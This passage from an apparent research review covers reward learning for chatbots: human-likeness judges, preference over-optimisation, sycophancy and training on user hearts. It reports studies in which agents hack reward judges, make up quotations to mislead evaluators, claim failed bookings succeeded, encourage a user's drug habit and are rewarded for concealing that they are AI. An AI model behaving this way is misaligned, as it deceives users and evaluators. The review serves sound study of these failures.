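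Their other example has the same problem. A sick child is talking to its mother, and the latent-variable model, speaking as the mother, promises to call the doctor and stay home. The imitation model only suggests going to the doctor. The first reply is what a mother would say, so it suits a model that simulates people, which is what Gandhi and colleagues set out to build. But an assistant cannot stay home with anyone. When the target is the probability of human replies, a model is rewarded for saying what a person would say, whether or not it is true of the speaker, so better prediction can make its false claims more convincing.

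The results also come from a single 3-billion-parameter model and one narrow collection of two-person conversations. They show that a weak judge can ruin a small model and that imitation avoids this, but not how a frontier model would behave under a strong judge.

### What a human-or-machine judge pays for

A judge can also see a single reply, without the real one for comparison, and decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. The theory of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward that would explain examples of behavior, shows what such a judge measures.

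Suppose people's replies are exactly what the best policy would produce. Solving the earlier formula for the best policy then gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [p_human(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a constant for each message.

A human-or-machine judge estimates the same ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of human and reference-model replies and learns to tell them apart as well as possible, its log-odds that a reply is human equal log(p_human / π_ref), which is the recovered reward with β set to 1.

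Suppose that 50% of people answer the message about a dead dog by asking what the dog was like, 40% offer condolences and 10% mention a pet of their own, while the reference model does these things in 20%, 79% and 1% of its replies. The judge's log-odds are then 0.92 for the question, −0.68 for condolences and 2.30 for the pet. Training on this reward at β = 1 reproduces people's mix exactly, which imitation would have done without a judge. At β = 0.1, the agent mentions a pet of its own in practically every reply. Only 10% of people do this, but the reference model does it so rarely that it is the strongest sign of a human. The reward is highest for replies that are much more common from people than from the model, and many of these would be false coming from a machine.

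Some developers base the reward only on the judge's verdict, giving 1 for "human" and 0 for "machine". In the same example at β = 0.1, the agent would then ask about the dog 95% of the time and mention its own pet 5% of the time. It would almost never offer condolences, although two people in five do. Adversarial training partly guards against this because its judge keeps learning, whereas a fixed judge can't adjust. Once the agent talks about its pet in every reply, the judge can learn to treat pets as a sign of a machine.

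### Echo-N1 and the judges it fooled

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, used fixed human-or-machine verdicts to train a companion agent for the company NatureSelect. They first trained the open model Qwen3-32B by imitation, then applied reinforcement learning with one reward for sounding human and another for empathy.

Zhang and colleagues first prompted leading general-purpose models to judge whether text was written by a human or a machine. The prompt listed signs of machine writing, such as stiff phrasing, emotional words that don't fit the context and abrupt changes of tone. During training, the reward kept rising while the policy's output grew stranger. One passage opens with "Secular morality?" twice, calls the reader free, brave and loved, and degenerates into "You, the socially anxious, you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light". When they showed it to Gemini 2.5 Pro,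 the model labelled it human with a confidence of 95 out of 100. Its explanation described the broken ending as a sign of strong emotion that an AI would struggle to imitate.

Zhang and colleagues kept these outputs as a test set of *hard negatives*, texts that people immediately recognise as machine-written but the models had misjudged. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5% of them correctly, GPT-5 28.1%, and a Claude Sonnet model 32.3%. On ordinary test lines the three scored between 42% and 51%, no better than chance if the set held equal numbers of human and machine lines. Zhang and colleagues suggest the models do poorly because developers train them to be helpful and harmless, which gives them little training in recognising human speech.

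The team therefore trained its own judges. For the human examples, pairs of annotators had chatted over four or five days, and language models supplied the machine examples. Editors had already removed typos and verbal tics from the human conversations and rewritten robotic phrasing in the synthetic ones, so the two classes were probably less distinct than their labels suggest. The training data came in three forms:

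- single lines without context, from which a judge can learn only wording and style;
- human conversations whose last reply came from a language model, so that the judge had to consider whether the reply fitted;
- conversations in which the last user message had been swapped with one from another conversation, so that even a human-written reply no longer answered it.

The third form resembles Cuayáhuitl's random lines. It teaches the judge that a natural sentence in the wrong place is not a natural reply.

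Zhang and colleagues tested two judges as rewards, one given only the reply and the other given the conversation as well. Only the judge with context proved usable in training, although it was less accurate on the test sets. It classified 89.5% of ordinary test lines and only 31.3% of the hard negatives correctly, compared with 90.8% and 90.6% for the reply-only judge. Training with the reply-only judge led to severe reward hacking. The policy produced natural-sounding lines that ignored the logic of the conversation, and the judge could not penalize them because its input did not include the conversation.

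A developer choosing between the two judges by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. The hard negatives were exploits that an earlier policy had found against earlier judges, and a new policy trained with a new judge found a different weakness. It is unclear why the judge with context worked at all, since it still accepted about two-thirds of the old exploits. Perhaps the empathy reward, which compared each reply with a decent reference answer, kept the policy from gaining reward by producing gibberish.

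The measured gains in human-likeness were small. On the human-likeness scale of CharacterEval, a public Chinese test of role-playing agents, the starting model scored 2.85. Imitation training raised the score to 3.08, and reinforcement learning added only 0.04. The gains in empathy look much larger. In the company's own test, the imitation model beat the starting model in 35% of comparisons, and the final model beat the starting model in 80%. In 30 simulated conversations with distressed users, the final model met the company's standard for success 14 times, while the starting model never did.

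These empathy figures warrant caution, partly because NatureSelect designed the tests and ran them on its own product. Gemini 2.5 Pro both supplied the reference replies for the empathy training and graded the results, so the final model may partly have learned to write what Gemini rates highly. The mark for natural language rose from 13.7 to 21.7 out of 30, but it came from a panel of four general-purpose models, and Zhang and colleagues had themselves found such models unreliable at recognising human speech. Training used both rewards, so the results do not isolate the effect of the human-likeness reward.

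### A checklist for private messages

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue*, listed criteria for what makes a chat seem human and rewarded an agent for meeting them. Their system, AnthroDial, imitates private messaging in Chinese. The agent plays a character with an age, a job, habits and gaps in knowledge, and talks to another character in a set situation. At each step it writes a message and chooses how long to wait before sending it, or it stays silent. It can therefore send a second thought a few seconds later, or drop a draft if the other character writes first.

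A large open model, Qwen3.5-397B, grades ten qualities with yes-or-no checks. Five apply to each message, including natural wording, length and consistency with the character. The other five apply to the whole conversation, including memory of earlier facts, sensitivity to feelings and initiative. Each group's score is 0.9 times the weighted average of its checks, plus 0.1 if every check passes. The message group counts for 70% of the total score.

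Most of the reward uses fixed weights, but 30% uses weights that shift during training towards whatever the agent does badly. Song and colleagues keep a running estimate θ of the agent's skill at each quality, from 0 to 1, and multiply that quality's weight by 1.2 − θ, so the multiplier falls from 0.7 at a skill of 0.5 to 0.25 at a skill of 0.95. They also reduce a quality's weight when a conversation scores far above or below the estimate. The shifting weights are meant to stop the agent from collecting easy points for natural wording while it forgets what the other person told it.

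A model with 27 billion parameters passed every check in 16% of conversations before training, 19% after imitation and 39% after reinforcement learning. The best model without this training, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 32%. However, the share of conversations that passed every check for initiative, such as asking follow-up questions or steering the topic, fell from 97% after imitation to 88% after reinforcement learning. The fixed part of the reward gives initiative less than half as much weight as keeping messages concise, and the agent improved from 88% to 97% on concision. Shorter messages may leave less room for questions.

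The doubling from 19% to 39% is hard to interpret, because reinforcement learning used the same judge and the same pairings of characters and situations as the final test. Song and colleagues report no human ratings, and even the imitation stage used conversations that models wrote and the system filtered, not records of people chatting. The result shows that an agent can learn to score higher with this judge in these situations. It is still unknown whether people would find the agent more human, and the hacked judges in *Echo-N1* are a reason not to assume they would.

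The checklist also gives the whole conversation a score of zero if the agent mentions being an AI, the same score it gives for dangerous advice. In their discussion of ethics, Song and colleagues say that a deployed system should disclose that it is an AI. A label on the screen could do that. But a lonely user might sincerely ask the agent whether it is real, and in training the agent received no reward for any conversation in which it answered truthfully.

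### When plain imitation is enough

Imitation is enough when developers have plenty of suitable data and want single replies in the style of the people in it. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, imitation brought a small model close to the quality of real replies, without a judge that the model could exploit. It also produced most of Echo-N1's gain on CharacterEval. For AnthroDial's smaller, 9-billion-parameter model, imitation raised the overall score from 74.3 to 91.9 out of 100, and reinforcement learning added half a point.

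Imitation works less well when the training data contain the wrong kind of conversation. Only 4.45% of Echo-N1's imitation data was high-quality companion dialogue, and a much larger share was role-play. After imitation, the model's score on a company test of memory, consistency and common sense fell from 45 to 29, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 35. Choosing better data might have prevented the loss with less effort than it would take to repair it with any reward.

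The case for reinforcement learning is stronger in long conversations, where an agent has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. Most of these experiments did not test that setting. Gandhi and colleagues trained on one reply at a time, and Echo-N1 learned to add a single reply to a conversation written in advance. AnthroDial scored whole conversations, and its larger model passed every check for consistency with earlier facts in 77% of conversations before training, 87% after imitation and 95% after reinforcement learning. This fits the theory, but the result relies on the same judge and situations as the rest of that test.

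Training an assistant to imitate people or rewarding it for resembling them does not remove claims that only a person could truthfully make, such as having a cat or a daughter. Developers have to take these claims out of the data before training, or add a separate reward for honesty that outweighs the reward for sounding human.

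## Experiments with rewards learned from preferences

Most developers reward an assistant for replies that people prefer rather than replies that resemble a person's. In experiments with such rewards, replies usually improve at first, then stall or get worse while the reward score keeps rising. Training can also turn raters' slight preferences, such as for longer or more agreeable replies, into strong tendencies in the policy. Experimenters can test whether these problems come from the raters' labels or the training by changing one and keeping the other the same.

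### Measuring over-optimisation

To check whether a higher reward still means better replies, researchers need to know the quality of a huge number of replies, and paying people to rate them all would cost too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from Ouyang and colleagues' work as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the replies had improved.

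They increased the pressure in two ways, by choosing the best of n replies for larger and larger n, and by reinforcement learning. They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 replies and 10 for the best of 60,000. The gold score R, counted from the starting policy's average, followed these curves:

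R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n,

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The fitted number a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains run out. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = a/2b = 2.5, where it is 1.25 standard deviations above its start. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 candidate replies per message. With 60,000 candidates, the gain falls to 1.16 standard deviations, although the proxy score is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

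Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they could be optimized against further before the gold score fell. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, much as stopping early would, but did not change the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

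As noted earlier, light-tailed errors that are independent of quality would not make the true score fall. For instance, if the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(noise))

points of true score. With equal variances, half of every gain is real. For the true score to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the replies that the proxy learned from. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may go on paying for length well past the point where it helps.

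The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so if it overrated flattery, more flattery would count as an improvement. The curves therefore measure the effects of a reward model copying its raters imperfectly, but not the effects of the raters' own mistakes.

### What later experiments have added

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it degrades in the same way. The study used GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that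 over-optimisation also persists when developers leave the model's weights unchanged and select among its replies.

In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found hacked replies that were well formed but redundant, overcautious or off the point. They compared their training method with ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and with the imitation model that both had started from. For two Llama models, their method beat the reinforcement-learning model more often than it beat the imitation model on all three dialogue tests, which suggests that ordinary training had made those models worse. The order was reversed on summaries, and for a Mistral model on two of the three dialogue tests. GPT-4 was the main judge, with human checks.

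A single KL limit also probably does not suit models of every size. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably with only a small KL divergence, and concludes that the useful KL budget depends on the model. Gao and colleagues had compared only two policy sizes.

They had also found no clean rule for how much preference data buys. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible replies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all replies suits any given message. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain in true score cannot exceed

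σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K comes from a general inequality that bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give the policy no information about any others. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so each extra comparison adds less to the possible gain.

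When data are the limit, the gain grows roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million multiplies log M by 1.5, so the gain increases by only about 22%. The KL budget worth using grows in proportion to log M, so it increases by about half.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, against 57% for M itself. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and only the larger proxies gave clear evidence for the square root. Like Gao and colleagues, they used no human preferences, but they left out reinforcement learning and only selected and reweighted sampled replies.

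In the theory, the proxy gives each reply its expected true score, given the comparisons. Optimising hard against such a proxy would eventually stop helping but would not make the replies worse on average. The falls in the earlier experiments therefore suggest that the reward models were wrong about unfamiliar kinds of reply, not merely trained on too little data.

### Length, formatting and favourite words

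A habit can start with a preference that is reasonable in the cases the raters saw. Suppose raters choose a reply with 100 extra words 55% of the time, because it usually contains more help. Under the preference formula, this is a score gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the reward model adds 0.2 for every 100 words, a reply with 500 extra words gains 1 point, which predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it. The raters were never asked about replies that long and might well dislike them. Training at β = 0.1 still multiplies the odds of the longer reply by more than 20,000.

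In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of the improvement over imitation that ordinary reward training had brought. The evaluations evidently favoured length somewhat, as the reward models did, so part of the apparent progress was just longer text. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

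*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar bias towards formatting. Human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured features such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. When the researchers added biased comparisons amounting to less than 1% of the data, the reward model came to strongly prefer a format. Best-of-n selection and further preference training then exploited this preference, since adding a list is easier than improving an answer.

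A reward model can learn such a preference even when its choices match those of its raters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that write a critique before choosing between answers. In one example, the model judged two answers about the causes of the French Revolution to be factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. A check that looks only at the choice would mark the model correct, and a policy trained on such choices might learn to write well-structured answers that contain errors.

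On a set of human-annotated comparisons, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself judged the critiques by how closely each matched a human one. A critique can differ from a person's and still be sound, so the true shares may be lower.

Juzek and Ward (2025) started with words that language models are known to overuse, such as "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, they recreated the rating stage with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained such words. Even a modest preference, if consistent, is enough to make a rare expression common, as the earlier calculation of a verbal tic showed. The experiment did not train a model on the participants' choices, so it supports the claim that raters favor these words, but the later steps from that preference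 to a model's verbal tic still rest on theory.

### Confident tone and agreement with the user

Confidence is harder to correct than length because it affects how raters judge an answer's other qualities. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied how assertive a model's answers were and asked people to mark the errors in them. People noticed fewer factual errors in assertive answers. So even if a developer asks raters to score accuracy separately from style, the accuracy scores will still depend partly on style. The paper also gives preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

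Besides finding the raters' preference for agreement described earlier, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested how preference models affect sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They used an Anthropic preference model to choose the best of many replies, then repeated the selection with only one change, adding a request for truthful answers to the model's input. The replies chosen with the request were less sycophantic. Optimizing replies more strongly for the unmodified preference model's scores increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

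Newer measurements are also mixed. As described earlier, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that raters had only a weak preference for agreement, much of it deserved. But public reward models favoured a user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of test questions. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" than when they tentatively suggested a wrong one. Shapira and colleagues also compared an imitation model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, and found that the further-trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often. This is only one pair of models, but it shows the effect in a trained policy, whereas most of their other tests relied on selection.

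Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that a shift in the rater's state could also bias choices, and proposes a way to audit for it. The remedy depends on the cause. Better instructions might persuade a rater who is trying to be kind to value corrections, but they will not help a rater who shares the user's mistake, such as the belief that muscle turns into fat.

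### Do wrong answers become more convincing?

Training a model on raters' choices might teach it to exploit any blind spots the raters have. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. In both tasks, the researchers could check whether the model's answer was correct.

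The reward for the reading task came from one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. 35 experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 programming students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know which outputs came from a reward-trained model.

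Evaluators approved more answers after training, although the models were barely more accurate. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
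| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators used all three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Even so, between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the task and reward, made more errors after training. The untrained model often defended one answer and ended up arguing for the other, which revealed that it was wrong. The trained model argued consistently and made up more convincing evidence. In one case it invented quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator replied that the statistics showed the answer was correct. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluator wrote.

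Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code behind these findings and found that the training differed greatly from ordinary preference training. This weakens the evidence that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead. The program cut the reading passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered, and the reward models did not receive the passages. Since the policy had no way to find the right answer and the reward model had no way to recognise it, the policy could learn only to argue plausibly. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the original code, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers.

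Chandna and colleagues then ran the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and a chance to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they tried the newer model with shortened passages, accuracy was barely better than guessing, but it did not fall as the reward rose, so shortening the passages was not the whole cause of the original decline. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they reran only one of the three combinations of task and reward. In programming, about a third of the problem descriptions had been shortened, and they doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

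In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original team argues that shortened inputs are common outside the largest laboratories. The team also says it withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, because real raters have no time to check a long article. The second point has some force for conversational agents, since a rater who compares two replies about the cold-soup café knows only what the message says about the town and is unlikely to look up more. However, the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and did not mention the shortened inputs or withheld passages. Its evaluators did accept more wrong answers, but the training mostly lacked the information needed to find the right ones, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a well-run system would learn to mislead.

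### Approval from users who are easy to please

Chandna and colleagues consider training on users' reactions more clearly dangerous than training on paid raters' choices. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already studied training on users' reactions, with language models playing the users. These simulated users wanted emotional support, help with a booking, advice about something they planned to do, or answers to political questions. They rated the agent's replies, and repeated rounds of training favoured the highest-rated conversations.

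The agents reliably learned harmful ways of pleasing people. A booking agent might claim that a failed booking had succeeded, and a support agent might encourage a user's drug habit when the user wanted to hear it defended. In one set of runs, only 2% of the users were susceptible to such tactics, and the agent learned to recognise those users and treat everyone else properly. A developer who read 50 of its conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

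Williams and colleagues tried two fixes during training. They mixed in examples of safe conduct, and they had an LLM judge remove problematic conversations before the agent learned from them. Both fixes helped in some settings, but in others the agent switched to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated susceptible users to respond well to bad advice, so the study does not measure how many real people would. But it shows that an average rating can hide serious harm to a few users, and the same danger applies to live training on users' reactions.

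### Warmth learned by imitation

Some of the same faults can appear without ratings or a reward to maximise. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the replies in a set of real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then trained five models of different sizes to imitate the rewritten replies. This raised the probability of warm text without any rater choosing between a warm reply and an accurate one.

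The warm models made more mistakes on factual and medical questions and were more likely to support conspiracy theories. The paper reports error rates 10 to 30 percentage points above those of the original models. The warm models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers ran the same procedure on the same conversations rewritten to sound cold. The cold models did not show the same rise in errors, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining in general, was the cause. The warm models also largely kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not just become less capable overall. One possible explanation is that warmth in human writing often goes with reassurance and a reluctance to correct people, so a model that learns warmth also learns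 these habits. The experiment does not test this explanation. It also does not show what would happen if a developer rewarded warmth and accuracy together, because the models learned by imitating warm text, which gave them no separate incentive to stay accurate.

### Raters or optimisation?

One explanation for failures in preference training is that raters reward the wrong things, which the model then learns to produce. Another is that training optimises too strongly for a reward that would be good enough under weaker optimisation. Several of these experiments varied one of these factors while holding the other fixed.

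In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the ratings could not be wrong because the gold model defined which replies were better. The researchers changed only how strongly they optimized against the learned reward model, and quality still eventually fell. Optimization can therefore make replies worse even when the ratings are faultless, because the reward model can misjudge replies unlike those in its training data.

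In Shapira and colleagues' best-of-n tests, described earlier, the same optimisation pressure raised or lowered sycophancy depending on which kind of reply the reward model scored higher. Sharma and colleagues also changed the outcome by altering only the preference model's input. Optimisation therefore produces sycophancy only when the reward favours it.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy improved, and the remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. This rules out the training algorithm as the cause of the misleading answers, but not the reward model, because a perfectly correct reward removes both the raters' errors and the reward model's errors.

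Raters' errors do lasting harm when the raters share them. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, and the best achievable score still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. Random errors cancel out over many comparisons, but if most raters share a taste, collecting more of their choices only makes the reward model learn that taste more exactly.

In the idealised formula for the best policy, raters' preferences and optimisation pressure affect the result only through the score gap divided by β. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering reply, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 57. If better instructions cut that majority to 55%, the gap falls to 0.2, but if a developer then halves β to 0.05, the multiplier is about 55, and nearly all the benefit of the better instructions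 is lost.

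## Trials with users and study participants

Some companies have rewarded agents for the reactions of real users, instead of using paid raters or simulated users as stand-ins. They evaluate the resulting agents with *A/B testing*, giving randomly chosen groups of users different versions and comparing how the groups behave. These tests cover huge numbers of conversations, but they measure only whether users react, keep typing or come back. Academic researchers have run smaller randomised trials that measure how people feel and behave afterwards. None of the trials below both trained an agent on users' reactions and measured whether those users were better off, so the evidence on whether people reward what is good for them comes from comparing the two kinds of trial.

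### Early rewards from users' behaviour

Conversation logs contain signs of what people liked, even if nobody asked them for a rating. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) computed several rewards from recorded conversations and trained chatbots on the recordings alone. In live conversations with people, their method did significantly better than earlier methods of learning from fixed recordings. The result shows that such signals can train a chatbot, but the study compared algorithms and did not test whether the signals track anything good for the user.

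Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, used similar signals on a much larger scale. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried three criteria for labelling a reply as engaging: whether the user sent at least a set number of further messages (just one, in the simplest version), whether the user did not ask for a different reply, and whether the user gave it enough stars. A reward model trained on such labels then chose the best of several candidate replies from a 6-billion-parameter model.

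Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a 30-day comparison of new users, with at least 10,000 in each group, retention (the share of users who come back) rose by more than 30%. Because the company assigned users at random, we can conclude that the reward caused more of them to return. For an entertainment app, that is some evidence that people enjoyed themselves. But a reward for getting an answer gives the same credit to "Wait, are you leaving me?" as to a good story if the user answers. The company also did not measure how users felt about the time they had spent.

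Longer conversations do not always go with more visits. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found that, among the heaviest users of an older chatbot called Zo, those with the longest conversations had fewer of them than average, and those with the most conversations had shorter ones. The study compares different people, so it does not contradict Chai's experiment, but it suggests that a reward for length may cater to one kind of user at the expense of another.

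### Training on hearts

Users of Meta AI, a general-purpose chatbot, can press and hold a message and choose a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the team built a set of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had one. Each example contained up to ten turns of earlier conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label for whether the reply got a heart. The team then trained a classifier based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the label.

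On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier scored replies that received a heart above replies that didn't about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It also sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals, since users seldom send a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues concluded that the classifier was probably useful only for tone and style.

The team then checked whether the classifier could predict how users would react to a new model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often live users gave hearts. This result is impressive, but the team had not directly optimised any of the ten versions for hearts. *Echo-N1* showed that a judge can do well on ordinary replies and still wrongly give high scores to a policy trained against it. Even a perfect correlation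 would show only that the classifier predicts hearts, not that it measures the quality of replies more broadly.

For the main experiment, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both learned from annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. During training, each model repeatedly sampled four replies and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty.

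| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the smaller gain in hearts and from 19% to 37% for the larger. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several messages from one user as if they came from different people. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

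The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but only differences between scores matter under the preference formula. A drop of 0.25 means that annotators would choose the more heavily heart-trained reply over the baseline reply about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally good. At the lower weight, they would choose the heart-trained reply about 48% of the time. Safety violations, measured on a separate set of test prompts, rose by 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and no further at the higher one.

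### Goodbyes to people who were staying

The extra goodbyes arose because users often give a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, when the chatbot is often saying goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The user's decision to leave had produced both the farewell and the heart, but the classifier learned only that they went together. Training then pushed the chatbot to say goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one high-scoring reply to a greeting, the chatbot said that it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight on hearts also answered a series of gibberish messages with repeated goodbyes.

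Saying "bye" more often barely increased the number of hearts. Per million messages, the version with a weight of 0.3 received about 280 more hearts than the baseline and, at the rates in the table, said "bye" in about 20,800 more messages. If those messages had also been twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have accounted for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. The rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues noticed when they read the replies. The habit could still grow during training because the reward came from the classifier, which could not distinguish a timely farewell from a pointless one.

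Both heart-trained versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline. Users might not notice this change as they would a stray "bye", but it may matter more. In one published comparison, a user says the day is going badly. Both replies offer to talk, but the baseline ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the higher-scoring reply ends by reassuring the user that tough times are temporary and listing resources.

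### Why return visits do not establish benefit

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. They compared users' first-day reactions with whether those users were active between days 8 and 14, controlling for how much they used the chatbot and its image generator that first day, among other things. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

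People who already like chatbots may send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the chatbot writes. If so, training it to attract hearts would not bring anyone back. The number of prompts on the first day partly reflects this fondness, but probably not all of it.

Even if hearts did cause people to return, this experiment would have had almost no effect on retention. The higher weight raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, an increase of 0.028 percentage points. The odds of returning rise by 8% for an increase of 10 points, so they would rise by about 0.02% for an increase this small. If 40% of users would have come back anyway, that is about 50 more people in a million. Han and colleagues report only the change in hearts from their live test, and list training for retention as future work.

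A user who returns doesn't necessarily benefit, either. Frank advice may lead the owner of the cold-soup café to drop the plan and need no more help with it. If the agent praises the plan instead, the owner will return for help with a menu, a loan application and, eventually, closing the business.

### A second team at Meta

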